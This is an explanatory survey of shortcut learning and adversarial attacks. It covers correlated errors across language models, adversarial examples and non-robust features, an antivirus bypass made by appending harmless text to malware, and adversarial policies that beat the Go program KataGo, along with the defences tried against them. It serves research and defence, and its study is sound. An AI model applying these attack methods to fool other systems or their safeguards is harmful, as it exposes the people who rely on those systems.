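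This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulty of the questions from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look difficult, and the formula will attribute the models' agreement to that difficulty. When the researchers included only OpenAI's models, the estimated correlation was very low, and it rose as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

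For prediction, however, it doesn't matter whether models agree because of the question or because they were trained similarly. Either way, if one model falls for a tempting answer, that is a reason to expect the next one to do so. The baseline matters more for using several models as independent checks on each other, or for finding out whether the blind spot is specific to AI.

Measuring agreement only when both models are wrong also leaves out how often the second model is wrong. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, took all the cases in which at least one of two models was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They corrected for chance agreement by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting the wrong options were on each question.

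They then tried to predict which of 38 models would fail alike, using the models' answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts. Their measure of difference relies on file compression:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is texts x and y joined together. If two answers take up 1,000 and 1,200 bytes when compressed separately, and 1,500 when joined and compressed, the distance is (1,500 − 1,000)/1,200 ≈ 0.42. If the answers have less in common and take up 2,100 bytes when joined, the distance is about 0.92. The researchers also compressed scrambled versions of the texts to remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

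Pairs of models that were further apart by this measure shared fewer failures on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. This relationship is weak. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank, and the interval included zero on six of the ten benchmarks taken individually. The measure can help someone choose two models that are less likely to fail together, but it doesn't identify which questions they will fail. Agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance. Because even the most different pairs agreed more often than chance, an attacker who has found a question that misleads one model has reason to try it on others, as researchers have done with attacks on Go programs.

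## From a natural failure to a deliberate exploit

A question that misleads several models becomes an exploit only if an adversary can find the blind spot with the access they have, produce an input that triggers it, keep that input fit for its purpose, gain something from the error, and succeed before the defender notices and reacts. Most of these conditions come from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, in which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treated an attack as a game between attacker and defender. They complained that defence researchers had mostly studied abstract games unconnected to any specific security problem.

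### What an attacker needs

Some attackers have a copy of the model and can calculate which changes to an input do the most harm. Others can only send inputs and read the answers, perhaps a limited number of times. These attackers have to use trial and error, or develop the attack on a different model and hope it transfers.

The altered input also has to remain useful to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match who has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. A black screen would get past the program, but nobody would watch it. The attacker can instead crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers want the attack to succeed and will put up with obvious changes as long as they can enjoy the match. Much of the research, by contrast, assumed that people must not notice the change.

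It also matters who moves first. If the attacker has to choose a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. But if the defender has to release the model first, the attacker can look for inputs the model gets wrong.

A serious failure can be useless to an adversary, as with the pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital. It could mislead doctors at a new hospital about many patients. But to exploit the shortcut, an outsider would have to make an X-ray look as if it came from somewhere else, and anyone able to tamper with the hospital's images could more easily swap two patients' files. It's also hard to see what an outsider would gain from a stranger's wrong diagnosis. If an insurer used the same detector to check claims, however, a dishonest clinic could profit by making healthy lungs look ill, and it would control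 the images. So whether anyone can exploit a shortcut depends on how people use the model as well as on what it learned.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, define the risk as the probability of an attack times its cost. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which is harder to fool but usually less accurate. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, attacks have no effect on the robust one, and all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the two models are then equally good if

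z = p · A

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth using only if it gives up less than 0.95 percentage points. But a successful fraud may cost far more than an honest mistake. If it costs k times as much, the same assumptions give

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 100, the robust model could be about 48 points less accurate and still be the better choice. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models, partly because attacks are unlikely and partly because other measures can often stop an attack more cheaply. The formula shows how much that conclusion depends on the damage a single attack can do.

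### Patterns that people cannot see

An attacker who can alter inputs freely does not need to start from a natural failure. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts a famous example in which researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. The attacker usually looks for a change δ to an input x that makes the model misclassify x + δ but alters no pixel by more than a small amount ε. A common limit is 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

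Many researchers had regarded these errors as aberrations, caused for instance by chance patterns in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they come from patterns that really do predict the answer. If the right answer y is +1 or −1 and a feature f assigns a number to each image, their definitions amount to

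useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) the attacker can cause > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but an attacker can make it misleading with small changes to the input. Suppose a certain pixel is always one step brighter than average in pictures of cats and one step darker in pictures of dogs. Its brightness predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker who may change each pixel by two steps can reverse that signal while leaving the cat's shape intact.

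To test whether networks use features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues took a training picture of, say, a dog, altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting collection looked like unaltered pictures with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

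In one version, they chose the false class at random, so the visible content of a picture gave almost no information about its label. In the other, they always replaced a given class with the same false one, so a network that learned from the visible shapes would, for example, label every real dog a cat. The table shows the accuracy on real pictures from CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and from a simplified version of ImageNet.

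| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, false class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed false class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helped with real pictures. The version with fixed false classes is the stronger evidence, because any visible features the network learned would have lowered its score.

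Unlike the grass behind a cow, a non-robust feature may work on every ordinary picture and fail only when someone reverses it on purpose. An attacker can then exploit a network that has no natural blind spot, and an ordinary test would find no failures. The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer from one network to another. Networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, so reversing those features can fool several networks at once. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the falsely labelled pictures, and the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

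Medical images contain such features too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with random false labels on five collections. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, the network trained on false labels scored 81.62%, where guessing would score 50%. They also trained networks on attacked images with the correct labels, which discourages the networks from using non-robust features. On tissue images, this lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. By the simple formula z = p · A, that loss would be worthwhile only if about 14% of the images were attacks, which is hard to imagine in a hospital. A better reason for this training may be that it raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78% on images with blur, noise and similar defects.

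### Errors or real regularities

Buckner asks whether non-robust features are real regularities that people can't see or by-products of how networks process images. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that they aren't all random noise, but Buckner points out that a useful pattern can still be an artefact. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, can be used to predict the position of the sun, but its shape and colours come partly from the lens, and it would be a mistake to take it for an object in the scene.

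However, a pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see striking contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might not understand how the birds choose their mates. Buckner speculates that networks which predict how proteins fold may similarly rely on complex patterns that people cannot grasp.

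He suggests two ways to tell the difference. One is to apply very different methods to the same data, since a pattern that appears with all of them is less likely to be a product of any one method. The other is to intervene, because a pattern that scientists could use to make a protein fold in a chosen way would hardly be an artefact. The transfer of attacks between networks is weak evidence of the first kind, because image networks have a lot in common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, that a feature must also be useful to models trained for other kinds of task.

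It makes no difference to an attacker whether the pattern is real, as long as the model uses it. It matters more to the developer, because removing a real regularity discards information about the answer, while removing an artefact might do little harm.

### Attacks that exploit something else

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes too. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, 2026) repeated the Ilyas experiment on CIFAR-10 and got similar results, with 62.0% for random false labels and 33.4% for fixed ones. But they also found attacks that did not seem to use non-robust features.

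To identify these, they trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random starting point. If an alteration changes the copies' outputs about as much as replacing the picture with a real one from the other class would, it probably manipulates a feature that all the copies use. If the copies' outputs hardly change, the attack exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. The table shows how many of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 were bugs if the cutoff is 1% or 10% of the change caused by a real picture.

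| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy under attack | Bugs (1% cutoff) | Bugs (10% cutoff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common among the weakest attacks and almost absent at 8/255. The large difference between the cutoffs fits the researchers' view that no sharp line separates the two kinds of attack.

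Bugs are much less practical for an attacker. Crawford and colleagues made attacks designed not to transfer, then slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the pictures. Only 3.9% kept the false label, compared with 95.1% for ordinary attacks. To use a bug, an attacker therefore needs access to the exact model and close control over its input. A printed sign in front of a moving camera would probably not be precise enough.

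Other work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, and when there are more directions than dimensions, they cannot all be at right angles. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is its strength, the network's reading of feature j is

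aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i

The sum is interference from the other features, and it is usually small because only a few features are present in any one input. But suppose 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.2. Each adds 0.01 to the reading, so together they add 1, as much as the target feature would add if it were fully present.

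Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a small artificial task. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps, and a standard search program found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction (a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it could keep all the classes separate, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the input features were uncorrelated, but 98% of the time when strong correlations led the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

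The results for image networks are less clear-cut. When Stevinson and colleagues forced a network to represent the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in two dimensions, the resulting overlaps predicted well which other classes an attack would make more or less likely (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

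Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggested that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made attacks easier, and that training on attacked inputs reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure of superposition.

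Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to store. When he trained it on attacked inputs, it dropped exactly the weak ones, which reduced interference. This shows that the two accounts are compatible, but Elimadi had made the strong features 30 times as strong as the weak ones, so the result is not very surprising. There are also rival explanations. For example, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes the problem to the very high dimension of the set of inputs that a network perceives as one class.

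An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate an attack without knowing which of these explanations is right. The cause matters more to an attacker without a copy, because an attack that uses widely shared features is more likely to transfer to the target model than one that uses a bug.

### Reusing a natural failure

These attacks are all artificial. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether non-robust features also cause mistakes on unaltered pictures, and whether such mistakes carry over to other pictures. The paper compared ordinary networks with robust ones on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. In the main comparisons, the ordinary network was wrong and the robust one right on 4.3% to 5.0% of the pictures.

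When the researchers removed the finest detail from these pictures, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. This suggests the fine detail had misled it, although any alteration would probably have corrected some errors, because they had selected pictures that the network got wrong. They then transferred the fine detail to pictures that both networks had classified correctly. This reproduced the original wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases, close to the 0.1% expected from picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels at random.

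So an attacker who collected the network's natural mistakes and copied the misleading detail would achieve almost nothing. Cutting 2% off the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group of failures, but a similar number of others joined it. The number of failures was therefore predictable, but an attacker needs a particular failure they can reproduce. A shortcut such as word overlap is much easier to reuse, because anyone can write another sentence that fits it.

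### Harmless text in malware

Outside the laboratory, attackers may not use such calculations, and simpler methods may be enough. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a joint study in which industry and academic researchers could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients, which measure how each part of the input affects the model's error.

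One such method worked against an antivirus product from Cylance that used a neural network to separate malicious programs from harmless ones. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found that adding certain harmless text to a malicious file often made the product accept it, according to the CERT Coordination Center's public security notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). This looks like a shortcut, since the text may be typical of harmless programs but doesn't change what the file does.

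The exploit reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, but Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. The notice does not explain the difference, and says that an attacker would need little effort either way.

It is less clear how far the case applies to machine learning in general. According to the notice, Cylance made some unusual design choices so that the model could also work as a whitelist, which lets approved programs through. If the whitelist was the main cause, the developers partly created the weakness themselves, and other products might not share it. The CERT Coordination Center still considers the model's overreliance on specific details an example of a common weakness in machine learning.

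The case meets most of the conditions for exploitation. The researchers found the weakness in a finished product, and malicious files were easy to alter and still worked afterwards. A criminal would gain from getting past the antivirus software, although other defences might still catch the file. The main obstacle for an attacker was the short time available. Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019, the day Skylight Cyber published its findings, and began distributing a patch automatically three days later. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the known version of the attack and make similar ones harder to find, but doubted that it had solved the general problem. Its notice describes tests by the researchers and the company but reports no attacks by criminals.

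### Tyres on bombers

In the autumn of 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres on their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reports an explanation from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Moore said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when it has tyres on its wings.

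The article treats this as confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare images from their sensors with stored images. That is plausible, because Ukraine had recently begun using missiles with infrared imaging seekers. But Moore's quoted remarks are mainly about how tyres affect vision models, and some observers had suggested that the tyres were meant to physically protect the bombers from drones. Even if the article is right about the purpose, it does not show that the tactic worked, since it describes no missile that missed a bomber because of the tyres.

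Even if the tyres did work, they would also be weaker evidence about shortcuts than the malware case. A seeker that matches images against a stored library might not be a trained network. If it is, it may fail because it wasn't trained on images of planes covered in tyres, whatever features it normally uses.

Still, the tactic has advantages for the defender of an air base, who is trying to fool the model. Tyres are cheap, and the crew can take them off before a flight. The defender doesn't need to hide them if the other side is slow to adapt. Moore warned that if it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day.

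To find out whether the tyres protected the bombers, one would have to compare strikes on aircraft with and without them, and allow for differences in the missiles and the weather. The success of an attack on a Go program is much easier to judge, because the attacker either wins or loses the game.

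## Go and chess programs with blind spots

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes its stones. For example, a lone stone in the middle has four liberties, so four enemy stones can capture it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

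KataGo was the strongest freely available Go program when the attacks described here began. It learned by self-play, adjusting its network to the results of tens of millions of games against itself. The network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search program uses these estimates to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With one visit, KataGo plays the network's first choice, and in 2022 it was about as strong as a weak professional at this setting. With 4,096 visits, it was much stronger than any human.

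### The ring attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. The attacker could not see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

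The first successful attacker exploited a scoring rule in computer Go. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, which then did not count until KataGo had captured them. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo was limited to one visit per move, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then changed KataGo's code to forbid such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

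Repeating the training against the corrected program produced an attacker that exploited a more serious weakness. The new attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. Then it surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside, as an amateur would see, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the whole ring.

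The ring attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers. The attacker used 600 visits per move. Its training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo's training.

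The ring attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the ring attacker. The attacker therefore did not win by playing better Go than KataGo.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero at 40,000 visits and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The attacker was at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its actual opponent's.

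People can adapt the attack to new opponents. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the game records and carried it out without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, ring attacks also work against Sai, Golaxy and FineArt.

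A weakness found in one program led people to the same weakness in others, which is the kind of successful prediction the pattern-of-failure argument needs. But the attacker found the ring by trial and error, without anyone having to diagnose KataGo first, and people worked out afterwards what the attacker was doing.

### Three defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against the latest version, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, which brought its total to 13% of KataGo's compute. After this training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000.

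Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. The table gives their main results. Visits are the defended program's, and every attacker used 600. Compute is the attacker's total training compute as a share of the defended program's.

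| Defended program | Attack | Visits | Compute | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
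| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues summarise the first defence by reporting that retraining the original attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. That summary omits the number of visits, which strongly affects the win rate. Against the December 2023 version of KataGo, for example, the ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used sixteen times as many visits.

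In the gift attack in the table, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently without accounting for a rule against repeating an earlier position, which prevents it from recapturing. One of the attacker's groups that had seemed lost then survives. The attack involves no ring, so knowing about rings would not have helped anyone predict this mistake. It is also less dangerous, because the attack works much less often when KataGo searches more, and Pelrine could reproduce it only at one visit.

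In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new ring and gift attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which made larger, oblong rings and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers did not test the larger type of network that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

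For the second defence, the researchers started with KataGo's 2022 network and alternated between training it against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the updated network. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that round's attacker at 256 visits. After nine rounds it could beat the first eight attackers, but the ninth won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Two attackers trained separately, without access to the intermediate versions, did well at 512 visits and badly at 4,096. So the defence made successful attacks harder to find but didn't eliminate them.

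How much compute an attack appears to need depends on what is counted. The 9% figure for the attacker with the larger rings includes training inherited from earlier attackers. Its additional training against KataGo took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the 41,511 that went into the May 2024 version. But nearly all of those 41,511 GPU-days went into playing Go well rather than into defence. The nine-round experiment allows attack and defence to be separated. Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defended versions took 282, so finding the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

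### The cause of the mistake

Wu had suggested that the type of network was the cause. KataGo and probably the other programs use convolutional networks, which first process small patches of the board. They might therefore have learned to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule, a shortcut that fails for large groups.

Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, the program played at about the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games. Training the attacker took more than four times as much compute as training the program, mainly because the program's training took only 563 GPU-days. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

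So the weakness doesn't require convolution, although convolution may contribute to it. Tseng and colleagues cite a program that combines the two types of network and handles a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional one, but is still vulnerable. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

Two positions on a smaller board show that the ring itself matters. Black is winning in both, and they differ by one stone, which breaks the ring in the second. At 512 visits, the transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% with the ring and 1.7% without it. At 2,048 visits, its estimate for the ring position fell to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues had made a similar comparison inside KataGo's network. A few channels in one layer responded very differently when the ring was present, and training on ring positions changed the same channels.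 These results show where the network treats rings differently, but they don't show what rule it follows.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays against itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and oversights. If neither side tries to surround a ring, neither learns that a ring can be in danger, and both can keep improving at everything else. All the programs known to have this weakness were trained in roughly this way.

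Nobody has shown that equally strong programs trained differently are free of this blind spot. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fault lies in deep learning generally. A lack of rings in self-play can't fully explain it, because KataGo kept failing on new rings after it had trained on many others. People see these variations as the same trick, so someone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the rest. The network apparently learned something narrower, perhaps because of simplicity bias, though no experiment has tested this explanation. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have worked in poker and the board game Stratego, but these too would have to be tested against retrained attackers.

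More search can partly make up for the network's errors. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits, Wang and colleagues found that it chose a correct move in eight at 500,000 visits. But an attacker trained against deeper search can adapt. In games it won against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against less search.

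A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, suggests that the gift attack and one of the later ring attacks depend mainly on this kind of delay. In the commenter's view, the disaster lies just beyond what the network can predict, so the search doesn't explore the moves leading to it. If so, these attacks don't all have the same cause.

### A chess program that rejects the right move

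The Go experiments can't show whether the network fails to detect that the ring is in danger, or detects it but doesn't use the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) investigated this question in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program also trained by self-play. They mostly studied its network without search. They applied the network's final output step to each of its 15 layers to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there.

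The researchers used puzzles in which one line of play clearly wins. In 8,648 of them, which they call forgotten puzzles, some middle layer favored the right first move but the final output did not. The same criteria gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting was fairly common among difficult positions. The right move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network switched to a quiet move.

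A middle layer could have found the right move by luck, so the researchers checked whether the network had looked ahead. They cut a single link inside the network that carries information from the third move of the solution back to the first. Among forgotten puzzles where the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first and other tests had detected look-ahead, cutting the link moved the right move out of first place in 29.9% of cases. At least in those puzzles, the network was therefore using information about later moves before it rejected the solution.

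Sandmann and colleagues attribute the change to a learned preference for safe play. When they altered the network's internal activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more under the best setting but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random alterations helped much less.

This is good evidence that caution plays a part, but besides recovering forgotten answers, the altered network solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. The alteration apparently made the network bolder in general, which helps with puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The last layer raises the network's rating in ordinary play from 1,670 to 2,268 points, so removing it to recover the forgotten puzzles would make the network a much weaker player.

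The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause either. The network learns to imitate the results of search, and on forgotten puzzles the search used in training gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. Such positions probably never came up in training, so a preference that works well in ordinary games went uncorrected. The complete chess program can also find these moves if it searches enough.

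The chess case resembles KataGo's in this respect, but the chess study involved no attacker, and nobody has tested whether an opponent could steer a game towards such positions. Nor has anyone shown that KataGo's network finds the right move in a ring position and then rejects it. Some of its channels respond to rings, but this shows only that the network detects the shape. The chess result is a reason to look for such hidden solutions in KataGo before concluding that it can't judge rings at all.

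### From Go to more capable systems

Gleave and colleagues, writing for the research organisation FAR.AI in 2023, took KataGo's failure as a warning that far more capable AI systems may remain exploitable. The Go results refute the assumption that a system becomes hard to fool once it is good enough at its task. In one later experiment, the transformer program became more vulnerable to the original attacker as more training made it stronger at Go.

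Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be unusually easy to defend. The attacker can only make legal moves, the program plays much better than people, and a program that resists attacks need not play worse in ordinary games. Defenders also had a clear target because they already knew about the rings. If defence fails under these conditions, Tseng and colleagues expect it to be harder in the real world.

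But Go favoured the attacker too. The original ring attacker played about a million games against a program that never changed, and the result of each game showed exactly whether the attack had succeeded. A fraudster testing a bank's software would have far fewer attempts, any of which might alert the bank, and the bank could update the software in the meantime. The win rates are therefore limited evidence about deployed systems. These obstacles offer less protection once an attack is known. Pelrine, for example, could use the ring against other programs without playing a million games first.

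Finding weaknesses may also come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for situations that a program handles badly and does not need to train an attacker. The paper contrasts this with the attack on KataGo, which took a lot of computation for training and search.

Applying the Go results to AI systems in general is still reasoning by analogy. These programs have similar designs and learned in similar ways, so their shared weakness is closer to one piece of evidence than to six. How worrying the case is also depends on the number of weaknesses. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* says KataGo may have one or two faults that more training could remove, or so many that a new attacker can always find another. Most of the successful attacks so far have been variations on the ring, which suggests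 a limited number of types, but the gift attack was new. Tseng and colleagues stopped after nine rounds because they had used up their compute, so it is still unknown whether more rounds would have fixed even the weakness they knew about.

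## Whether shortcuts can be removed

According to the persistence premise, developers cannot easily remove the weakness. Whether that is true depends on their aim. They may want a model to be more accurate on familiar kinds of data, to fail less often when a shortcut happens to mislead it, or to withstand an adversary who changes tactics after each repair. A repair that achieves one of these aims may not help with another, and may even make it harder to achieve.

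### Waterbirds

Known shortcuts are the easiest to remove. The usual test is Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto water or land. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test a new training method. Models must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds in the training pictures appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

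If new pictures had the same mix as the training pictures, a model could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. Researchers therefore divide the test pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and compute the accuracy within each. The lowest is called the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network that scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

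Their remedy, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), changes what training minimises. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises

max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

where L₁ is the average loss over the examples in group 1, and so on. The training program gives each group a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For each training example, it multiplies the weight of the example's group by e^(η · loss), rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again, and adjusts the model in proportion to the group's new weight. Suppose there are two groups with weights of 0.5, η is 0.1, and the program processes an example with a loss of 0.2 from one group and an example with a loss of 2.0 from the other. The weights become about 0.46 and 0.54. A group that keeps having high losses therefore has more and more influence on the model.

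At first this raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. The networks had memorised the training pictures, so the loss was almost zero in every group and weighting the groups differently had almost no effect. To prevent this, Sagawa and colleagues stopped the training early. With ordinary training, early stopping reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 6.7%, because the network fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare one. With GroupDRO, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.0%, and further tuning raised it to 91.4%. Simply showing the network all four groups equally often gave 88.0%.

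The best GroupDRO network had an average accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for the best ordinary network. Some loss is expected because, as long as most waterbirds appear on water, the background helps identify the bird. A model that stops using it misclassifies some birds it would otherwise have got right. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore reject GroupDRO.

### Two cheaper methods

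GroupDRO requires someone to label the background of every training picture. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoided most of this work. They trained a first model for a limited time and listed the training examples it got wrong. They then trained a second model on the same data, but repeated each listed example many times. On Waterbirds, pictures of waterbirds on land made up only 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the list, which contained 87.5% of them. The second model's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training.

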